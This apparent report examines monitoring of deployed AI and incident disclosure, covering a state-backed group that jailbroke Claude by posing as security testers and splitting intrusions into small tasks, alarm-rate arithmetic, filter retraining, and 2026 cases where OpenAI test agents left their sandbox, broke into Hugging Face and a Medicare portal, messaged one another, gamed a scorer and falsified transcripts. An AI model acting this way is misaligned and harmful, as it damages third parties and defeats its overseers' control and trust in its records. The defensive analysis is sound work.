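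How much protection a low attack success rate gives depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. A stranger who emails instructions to an office assistant often can't see whether they worked, and a thousand such emails would look suspicious. But the attacker may be able to buy the same assistant, practise on it in private, and send the victim only an email that worked. Attacks also carry over between models, so practising on a different product can help. Alternatively, a criminal could send one email to each of 10,000 companies. At a 0.2% success rate, that would compromise about 20 of them, unless someone noticed the early attempts and warned the rest.

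## Monitoring in use: a detected espionage campaign and rapid repair of defences

An operator can notice early attempts only if it watches how people use a model after release. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company caught in mid-September 2025 using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. The attackers jailbroke Claude only to use it against their targets, so the affected organisations may never have used Claude themselves.

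### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic labels the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group directed Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands, to look for weaknesses in a target's network, break in, collect passwords and sort the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

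Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the attackers posed as employees of legitimate security companies and said that Claude was helping with defensive tests. The lie was plausible because companies do hire outsiders to break into their systems and report the holes, and an honest tester's requests look much like an attacker's. The attackers also used software that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the instance doing it had no information about the wider plan.

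Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

The cover story worked long enough to get the campaign started, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type them. Anthropic doesn't say how long the group had been active before it was detected, which would be the best single measure of how well the monitoring worked.

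The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, without waiting to understand the whole operation. This stopped some of the harm sooner but risked warning the attackers. Anthropic also notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities during this time. It told the public on 13 November, about seven weeks after the investigation ended.

The private notices probably mattered more than the bans. Anthropic could close accounts and change its filters, but only the targets could remove the intruders from their networks. In one case in the report, Claude created a new user account inside a victim's database so that the attackers could return. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions, and those teams would not have needed Claude to get back in. The report does not give the number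 of targets Anthropic notified or the dates of the notices.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise with its report, although security companies usually do. These are the internet addresses, domain names and file hashes that other organisations can search for in their own logs. The Stack collected complaints about this, including one from a security specialist called djnn, who objected that readers could verify little of the report and that it did not explain how to recognise an AI agent on a network. By contrast, a month before Anthropic's report, the security company Volexity had published indicators for another group that it believed was using language models.

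File hashes might have been less useful here than usual, because the attackers relied mostly on openly available tools that legitimate security testers also use. But a list of the attackers' internet addresses would have let organisations other than the thirty known targets check whether they had been targeted too.

According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence for attributing the campaign to China. Withholding evidence can be justified, because attackers who learn how they were identified can avoid the same mistake next time. But outsiders then have to take the claim on trust, as they do with Anthropic's accusations about distillation.

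Other critics questioned how much Claude had done. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security researcher Dan Tentler asked why attackers should get what they want from a model 90% of the time when everyone else struggles with refusals and nonsense. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, said the attackers had invented nothing new. The article also cites the low success rate and raises the question of whether human hackers would have done better.

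Tentler's question has a partial answer. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had used a publicly available version of ChatGPT earlier that year to build a similar framework, which automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Anthropic also admits that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Claude may well have done 80% to 90% of the work but produced a much smaller share of the useful results.

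Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate openly released models out of existence. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since its report ends by recommending AI for cyber defence, which it sells. But LeCun was not neutral either, because Meta released models openly. The critics mostly disputed the campaign's importance and the quality of the evidence, and none offered evidence that the campaign had not taken place.

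### From a log entry to a ban

Monitoring for misuse starts with a log in which the operator records which account opened a session, when, and with which version of the model, what the user and the model wrote, and which tools the model called. Ordinary security logs leave most of this out. ExecutiveGov, reporting on NIST's May workshop, says that monitoring networks, devices and log-ins may miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. Even good records need organising. Microsoft (2026) says that security teams already see signs of injection attempts and unexpected data access in Copilot, but that these separate signals don't give them a coherent account of what happened.

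A classifier then scores each request, each reply or both. It is usually a model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable use, and the operator chooses the score above which the system acts. A classifier that runs before the user sees the reply can stop the harm, but it has to be fast and use little compute. Slower checks can run afterwards and flag a session for review.

Next, software looks for patterns across an account's sessions and across accounts. This step was essential for GTG-1002, because a classifier that read the small technical jobs one at a time would probably have passed most of them. The operator can look for request rates too high for a human, repeated activity involving the same outside network, or several accounts that share a payment card. Microsoft's security blog suggests other signals, such as a sudden rise in user complaints or a shift in the classifier's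 confidence scores after a model update. It warns that without such signals, a company may first hear of an incident from social media.

Analysts read what remains. They may be able to find out whether a supposed security tester has a contract with the company being tested, which a classifier cannot detect from the conversation alone. They can then limit the account, ban it, warn the target or decide that nothing is wrong. If they find a new kind of attack, they can add it to the classifier's training examples.

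### Why most alarms are false

The analysts' workload depends heavily on how rare misuse is. Suppose people open 10 million sessions with a model in a day, and 100 of those sessions are malicious. If a monitor catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it raises 99 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are true.

If m is the share of sessions that are malicious, c is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, then the share of alarms that are true is:

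mc / (mc + (1 − m)f)

When m is tiny, the number of alarms depends almost entirely on f. In this example, raising c from 99% to 100% would add one true alarm, while halving f would remove 25,000 false ones.

Automatically cutting off every flagged session would interrupt about 500 harmless users for each attacker. If analysts instead spent five minutes reading each flagged session, the day's alarms would take about 4,200 hours, or more than 500 people working eight-hour days.

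A second stage makes the number of alarms manageable. Suppose a slower, more careful check examines only the 50,100 flagged sessions, keeps 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones. Analysts then receive about 94 true alarms and 500 false ones, so roughly one alarm in six is true, and reading them takes about 50 hours. However, the two stages together miss six malicious sessions, whereas the first stage alone misses one.

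That calculation overstates how well the second stage performs, because the harmless sessions that reach it already look like attacks. If the second stage worked from the same text as the first, it might wrongly flag 20% of them, leaving about 10,000 false alarms. It will do better if it has information the first stage didn't.

One option is to look at each account's history. Suppose the 10 million sessions come from 500,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and five of those accounts produce all 100 malicious sessions. If analysts review only accounts with at least three flagged sessions, they will almost certainly see all five, along with about 67 innocent accounts. In practice they would see more innocent accounts, because false alarms cluster in certain accounts. A professional security tester, for example, might set off the monitor every day. Attackers can also spread their work over more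 accounts, as the companies accused of copying Claude allegedly did.

### Retraining a filter from one example

When analysts find a new jailbreak, the developer can block that exact text at once, but attackers will reword it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way to block the whole family of similar jailbreaks. People had been publicly breaking new defences within hours of release, so they suggested that developers stop relying on a perfect defence and instead watch for successful attacks and repair the filter quickly after each one.

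To repair the filter, the developer takes one successful jailbreak and has a language model summarise the trick. The model then writes many variants that use the same trick to ask for different things. The developer retrains the filter on these variants and on ordinary harmless requests, so that it learns to tell them apart. Finally, the developer tests the new filter on fresh attacks, and on harmless requests to see how many it wrongly refuses.

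Peng and colleagues tried this on six kinds of jailbreak, including requests written in cipher, requests that developed gradually over a long conversation, and prompts padded with examples of a model misbehaving. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each protected by the filter Llama Guard 2. From one example of each kind of jailbreak, the team generated 1,000 variants. The retrained filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It also cut the success rate of modified versions that the team had held back from training, such as Morse code in place of the ciphers, by a factor of more than 15.

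The variants accounted for much of the improvement. Attacks of both sorts succeeded 12% of the time on average when the team retrained the filter on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when it used the full set of variants. The team also had a model write text-matching rules, which is closer to what a hurried engineer might do. The rules worked well on attacks of the same kind but much less well on the modified versions.

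False refusals rose only slightly, but the test was easy. The harmless requests came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, in a version that software had filtered to remove inappropriate content. It therefore probably contained few of the requests that a filter is most likely to refuse by mistake, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a legitimate security tester's question about break-ins. The team also notes that the original filter had probably not been trained on conversations from this collection, so part of the retrained filter's good performance may come from having been trained on them.

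### How well updated filters hold up

The modified attacks in that study were not revised after the filter changed. In the October 2025 experiment on twelve defences, attackers who could revise their texts beat the four filters in 71% to 94% of scenarios, but the filters were not retrained during the attack. Neither study therefore measures what happens in a live service, where attackers and defenders both keep adjusting.

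The results from live services are hard to interpret. After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and started work on earlier detection, but its report gives no before-and-after figures. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 tracked groups in its entry for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. The count alone doesn't show whether many attackers still got past the improved classifiers for a time or Anthropic had become better at catching them. Anthropic's updated defences against distillation apparently cut the data that copiers collected by 90% or more, but some copiers reportedly moved to OpenAI's models.

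Rapid repair also depends on someone acting on the example. The researcher who sent SpaceXAI evidence of a chemical-weapons jailbreak had done the hardest part but got only an automated reply. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise successful jailbreaks after the event, so their figures leave out the work of searching through 50,000 alarms to find them.

They also acknowledge that the method works better against some kinds of misuse than others. GTG-1002 needed Claude for hours at a time against each target, which gave Anthropic a chance to notice and intervene. If a single answer contains everything someone needs to cause serious harm, retraining the filter the next day can stop later users but not the person who already has the answer.

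### Repair in the first hour and the first week

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets out a timetable for such repairs. In the first hour, the team blocks known harmful inputs, turns on filters or restricts access, without waiting to find the cause. Over the first 24 hours, it uses software to find related inputs and extends these measures to them. Peng and colleagues' variants would be most useful at this stage. Lasting changes to classifiers, the model or the surrounding system take days or weeks. Microsoft's blog post calls lists of blocked inputs "a losing proposition as a permanent solution" but says they are necessary at the start.

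Microsoft also wants a watch period after each stage, because a language model may give a different answer to the same input. If a fault still occurs in 1% of attempts, a team needs about 300 independent tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A conventional patch is easier to verify because the engineer can usually rerun the input that caused the failure and see whether the failure recurs.

This is sensible advice, although Microsoft gives no results from incidents in which it followed the timetable. It also depends on decisions made beforehand, because an engineer who needs three managers' permission to switch off a feature will not do so within the hour. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul's (2026) slides for NIST's workshop, describes the opposite danger, in which teams improvise and do more damage than the attacker. For instance, returning to an older model can break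 other services that depend on the new one. Saul recommends deciding in advance how each option would harm the business and who may accept that harm.

### Evidence that privacy settings erase

Microsoft says AI systems commonly default to minimal logging, short retention periods and anonymised inputs, which leave investigators with less evidence of what appeared on a user's screen, which data the model used and how an attack worked. Saul says many AWS customers lack logs of prompts, replies and agents' decisions when an incident begins, and nobody can create those logs afterwards.

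He advises companies to keep logs for at least as long as they take, on average, to detect an incident. A company that deletes prompts after 30 days but usually needs 60 to notice an intruder will have lost the first month of records by the time it starts looking, including perhaps the only record of how the attacker got in. A company that keeps logs only for the average detection time would still lose the earliest records of any incident that takes longer to detect, so a cautious company would keep them longer.

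Privacy advocates have good reasons to oppose keeping complete logs of chatbot conversations. People discuss their illnesses, marriages and employers with chatbots, and someone could steal the logs or an employee could browse through them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict between monitoring and privacy, based on three workshops held for NIST in 2025, with more than 250 participants, and a review of 87 papers. The report collects practitioners' difficulties without measuring how common each one is, but it shows why the obvious compromises are unsatisfactory.

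Even with names removed, logs may still identify the person using an agent through the times and details of its activities. Another approach is to report only general patterns of use, as Anthropic's Clio tool does. This protects individuals better but loses detail. A summary might show a surge in requests to scan networks, but an investigator needs to know which accounts sent them. Clio's designers also say that it cannot establish for certain what a user intended.

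Privacy rules also restrict what an operator can pass on. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that its promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. A developer could therefore have good evidence of an attack but be unable to show it to another developer, or to the cloud host whose records would contain the rest of the evidence.

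As a compromise, an operator could keep full logs for a short time, keep flagged sessions for longer, and record the name of every employee who opens them. This would probably work for an obvious attack, but less well for a campaign like GTG-1002, whose early requests might have looked harmless and so been deleted first. The operator therefore has to choose between keeping more innocent people's conversations and losing records of how some attacks began. Microsoft advises making that choice before an incident, when there is time to debate it. NIST is considering changes to its guidance on logs, according to ExecutiveGov.

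### Too much to read

Logs are of little use if nobody can examine them. Rao and colleagues report concerns that human reviewers cannot match the speed and complexity of AI systems, that qualified staff are hard to hire, and that monitoring can cost too much. One workshop participant said that building monitoring tools requires customers' support, because customers otherwise have no incentive to pay for the extra feature. In the GTG-1002 case, the attackers would not have paid extra for better monitoring, and the affected parties were not Anthropic's customers in that transaction.

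Companies increasingly use models to review monitoring data. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from its investigation, and Microsoft says its response teams use AI to examine more output than people could. The volume of data probably makes this unavoidable. But attackers can fool the reviewing model too, so people still need to check a sample of the sessions it marks as harmless, or its mistakes will go unnoticed.

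Reviewers of AI misuse may spend days reading violent or exploitative material, and Microsoft warns that exhaustion affects their judgement. It recommends rotating staff, scheduling breaks and learning from content moderation teams. It acknowledges that these measures leave fewer people available at any moment, so companies will presumably be most tempted to drop them during an incident.

### Models that nobody monitors centrally

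Anthropic could catch GTG-1002 because every request went through its servers, but it would have missed any work the group did with other companies' models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private computer leaves no record with the developer and has no account to ban. A participant in the NIST workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A company that hosts an open model for others can still monitor its own customers, but an attacker can change hosts or buy the hardware to avoid this.

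The Stack quotes a well-known security researcher, the Grugq, who asked why Chinese hackers had to use an American model if China was doing so well in AI. In 2025 they may have used Claude because it was better at the work. By late 2026 a similar group could have downloaded GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that a US government testing centre judged the most capable open one for cyber tasks. No developer would then have been able to notice the attack. The targets would have had to find the intruders in their own network logs, and a list of addresses from an earlier victim would have helped greatly.

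## Two agent breaches of 2026 and the delay in telling those affected

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers, found intruders in its network. They were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, but Hugging Face could not tell who had sent them. A month earlier another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency that runs the portal noticed nothing until OpenAI emailed it in September. Under US guidance of October 2026, both events would count as control incidents, because neither OpenAI nor an adversary had told the agents to enter those systems. The organisations involved still had to take most of the steps they would have taken after a break-in by criminals.

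### Hugging Face, July 2026

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that were stuck left their test environment to look for another way to pass. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and Willison's notes on an OpenAI conference talk, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

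| Date | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Nothing | One team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | Nothing | Security staff opened an incident over an outage that agents had caused, without grasping what the team had seen in May |
| 11 to 13 July | Intruders were in its production systems; it detected them early in the week of 13 July | Its tests were running |
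| 16 July | It announced an attack by an autonomous agent system, model unknown | It read the announcement and asked whether OpenAI was affected |
| 19 July | No change | An alert about unusual use of credentials revealed agents inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | The agents were OpenAI's | The agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's preliminary findings | It announced its part in the attack |
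| 26 August | The reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | The same |

The observation in late May was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' messages or did not see why they mattered. Their team rebuilt the damaged system, which happened to delete the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July OpenAI had also told the maker of the affected software about a flaw the agents had found. That took only days, yet in about six weeks news of the agents' behaviour had not got from one part of OpenAI to another. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

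OpenAI was also watching these agents less closely than it watches its customers. It had left off some of the safeguards it uses on public products so that it could measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI states in its technical report that the guardrails on those products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. A guardrail that blocks hacking attempts would have ruined a test of hacking ability, but a monitor that only alerted staff would not necessarily have done so.

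Hugging Face knew what had happened to its systems from a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions and a list of the credentials they had touched. That was enough to close the way in, rebuild the compromised machines, replace the credentials, inform law enforcement and advise users to replace their own credentials. Hugging Face did not know what the intruders wanted, and although OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, which would have explained this, it did not know to look for Hugging Face in it.

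The two companies were in contact on 16 July, but neither recognised the connection. Hugging Face had extracted technical indicators of the attack but did not include them in its public notice. If OpenAI had received them that day, it could have searched its own records four days sooner. The notice did say the attacker seemed to be using software built for security research, running across many short-lived sandboxes. That description might have prompted OpenAI to check, since it was running a very large hacking test at the time.

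The connection came out almost by accident. On 20 July, as Willison recounts, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruders had used them. In its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but readers could conclude that OpenAI had traced the whole attack by itself.

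Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse the log, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Its response plan had not foreseen this problem. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly released Chinese model, on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. The false alarm was serious because it denied help to a victim in the middle of an emergency. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models.

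### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its technical findings. It also invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study why the agents behaved as they did. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

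METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read from a collection of about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, though METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to the conclusions.

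OpenAI also limited the study to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs. The researchers could therefore establish that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, but not why the warning in May went no further. The public has only OpenAI's account of that. METR acknowledges that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants outsiders to lead or review the investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data.

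METR's outside study, though limited, corrected OpenAI's 21 July statement that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. It found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many already had the answers and wrongly believed that the scorer would reject them for having cheated.

### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

The agent in the Australian case was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. After it was denied access to unpublished data on one health agency's website, it entered the Medicare statistics portal, run by the government agency Services Australia, and copied public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

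The Medicare breach happened on 18 June, US time. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September. Documents released to the Australian parliament on 23 November show what followed, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out their contents hour by hour.

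OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am in a mailbox for members of the public to report security flaws. Staff checked it once a day and saw the message about 35 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. That evening they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. The country's AI Safety Institute heard the same day, after a ministerial adviser texted to ask whether anyone had told the institute.

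The staff had reason to check the report before acting, because the mailbox also receives hoaxes. The mailbox is a reasonable place for a stranger to report a flaw, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already used one, and a company of its size could have telephoned someone. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI reported the breach unacceptable when he announced it on 23 September. He also asked why the government's own systems had missed it, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

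OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting anyone. He told the committee that OpenAI had since learned that partial information is better than none. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

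### Time to detect and time to notify

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the figure that most reports of the Medicare case repeat. The 84 days include both the delay in noticing the breach and the delay in reporting it, which have different remedies.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From first access until OpenAI found its agents responsible | 9 days (11 to 20 July) | 54 days (18 June to 11 August) |
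| From then until OpenAI told the affected party | Same day | 30 days (to 10 September) |
| From first access until anyone told the public | 5 days | 97 days |

The 84-day count slightly favours the critics because it runs from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. On either country's calendar, the delay was 83 days. Nearly two-thirds of that was time taken to detect the access, which better monitoring could shorten. The remaining month resulted from a decision about when to notify those affected. Hugging Face did not have to wait like this, partly because it had detected the attack itself and OpenAI had to call it anyway.

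Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI agents, has tried to measure such delays across more incidents. Its ledger, described in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, covers 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which an agent caused harm that its operator had not intended. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only about 14 of the disclosures (24%) gave the full root cause, and about 7 (12%) gave the exact model and version.

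Manifold benefits if disclosure looks poor, and its 70-day figure needs careful interpretation. The figure covers the time from the first action to publication, so it includes detection time and doesn't show when the affected party was told privately. By that measure, the Medicare case took 97 days. The Hugging Face case could be 5 or 10 days, depending on whose announcement Manifold used.

The ledger also omits unpublished incidents, including those still under investigation. An incident from September 2026 could be in the October edition only if its operator disclosed it within two months. Because slow disclosures of recent incidents are missing, the true median delay is probably longer than 70 days.

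The 59 incidents may not be independent, because a developer that searches its old records may publish several cases at once. METR has documented 44 incidents, while the Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar counts more than 80. Deciding whether a root cause is "fully" disclosed also takes judgement. The 12% figure is the easiest to check, because it depends only on whether a notice names the model and version. Naming them is less useful when the model is unreleased. OpenAI calls the main model in the Hugging Face attack "Internal Model 1", and other companies can't tell from that name whether they use something similar.

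### The records an investigation needs

To find out why an agent did something, an investigator needs what the insurer would have needed to reproduce its assistant's leak: the model version, the settings, the full input and every tool call. Other records matter too:

- **The agent's reasoning:** anything it wrote out before it acted, with times.
- **Its limits:** the tools and permissions it had, and which safeguards were on.
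- **What it read:** copies of the web pages and files as they were at the time, since their owners may change or delete them.
- **The affected system's own logs:** a record that the agent's operator does not control.
- **The human response:** which tests or monitors flagged the behaviour, who saw the warning and what they decided.

The founders of AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, ask for much the same in a commentary for SC Media. They include the last item because it shows where an organisation's safeguards failed. In the Hugging Face case, that item was the record of the May warning, which the outside investigators were not asked to examine.

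The affected system's logs are important because an agent's own record may be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making one command appear in the record as another. METR's two main sources both came from OpenAI, while Hugging Face had another source. According to Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions from logs the agents had left on an outside service and compared them with its own platform's logs. If the two agree on an action, the agents' account of it is probably reliable.

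The transcripts were too long for METR's researchers to read in full, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The researchers' data was also missing a small part of the relevant activity.

The affected party's logs may also be deleted before it learns of the breach. TechRadar's contributor notes that companies typically keep such logs for 90 days. On that schedule, OpenAI's email would have left Services Australia six days to save the earliest evidence, and its staff took five to confirm that there was a flaw. He gives two other examples of delay. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. By the time Google confirmed the Gemini breach, the companies' logs from the day it happened could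 well have been gone.

### When delay is reasonable

A developer does have to check a suspected breach before reporting it. OpenAI found the Medicare access while searching billions of past runs, which was bound to produce many false alarms. Reporting every suspicion to the organisation concerned would overwhelm security teams with messages like the hoaxes in Services Australia's mailbox. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was spending over $500,000 a day on computing for the review.

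Early notices can also mislead. OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive was at best incomplete. Before that, AWS had to correct its early assurance to Amazon Q's users. Customers will be less likely to believe a company that has told them they are safe and then that they may not be.

Companies should probably say less at first. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face admitted that it did not know which model was responsible or whether customers' data was affected, and very little of the notice needed correcting. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends OpenAI's successive updates on similar grounds, arguing that a dated correction shows what a company knew and when, and that the real failure would be to change the claims silently.

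The need to repair a flaw can also justify delaying a public announcement, as it did with EchoLeak, and Services Australia wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without its agreement. But it didn't justify a delay in telling the agency, because only the agency could repair the portal. The flaw was still there when the agency's staff tested it in September, so anyone else who found it during the month OpenAI spent checking its facts could have used it too. OpenAI knew on 11 August that its agent had been inside a government server. It could have told the agency so in two sentences and sent the analysis later.

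OpenAI's framework for reporting such incidents, published six days after the email, puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", though Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI still intends to publish an initial notice of these cases as soon as possible. Publishing slowly is defensible if the affected party has already been told. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), Kwon told the October hearing that the company now monitors its tests in real time, and that this had let it inform the New South Wales government of another unauthorised access within 48 hours.

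In November the Australian government published the outcome of its review of the Medicare breach and again called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It accepted all 18 recommendations, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. They include compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time and a possible criminal offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of Australian coverage, adds that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. This would help because a deadline alone does not ensure reporting when a developer finds an old breach in its own records, as OpenAI did, and may be the only one who knows about it. The government had not yet said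 how long companies would have to report, or whether the time would run from the breach or from its discovery.

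## Reporting duties in the European Union, California and New York

When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, Australia had no law requiring developers to report AI incidents. The European Union and California had such laws, and New York had passed one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws don't cover every incident. California's emergency office, for example, concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face.

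### What California and New York require

*SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
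- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

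If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Every frontier developer has to report, but the state can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. By comparison, OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day on computing for its search for old incidents.

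New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed to rewrite much of it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she signed the following March align the act with California's law. New York still has a stricter reporting deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives as 72 hours. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that New York also requires a report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California requires one only when an incident has definitely occurred.

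### What the European Union requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the developers of the most capable models on the European market. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

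- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague, and "without undue delay" is also imprecise. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets specific deadlines. Signatories send a first report within two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harms. They send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer that doesn't follow the Code or a recognised European standard has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

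*Article 73* of the Act (2024) separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices, to report incidents within 15 days to the authority that supervises the market in the country where the incident occurred. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that prices health insurance, but probably not an insurer's claims assistant.

Article 73 has little practical effect so far because providers have no high-risk systems to report on until the high-risk rules apply. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

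| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident with at least a reasonably likely link to the system | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, or reasonable belief in one |
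| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, less for the gravest harms | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
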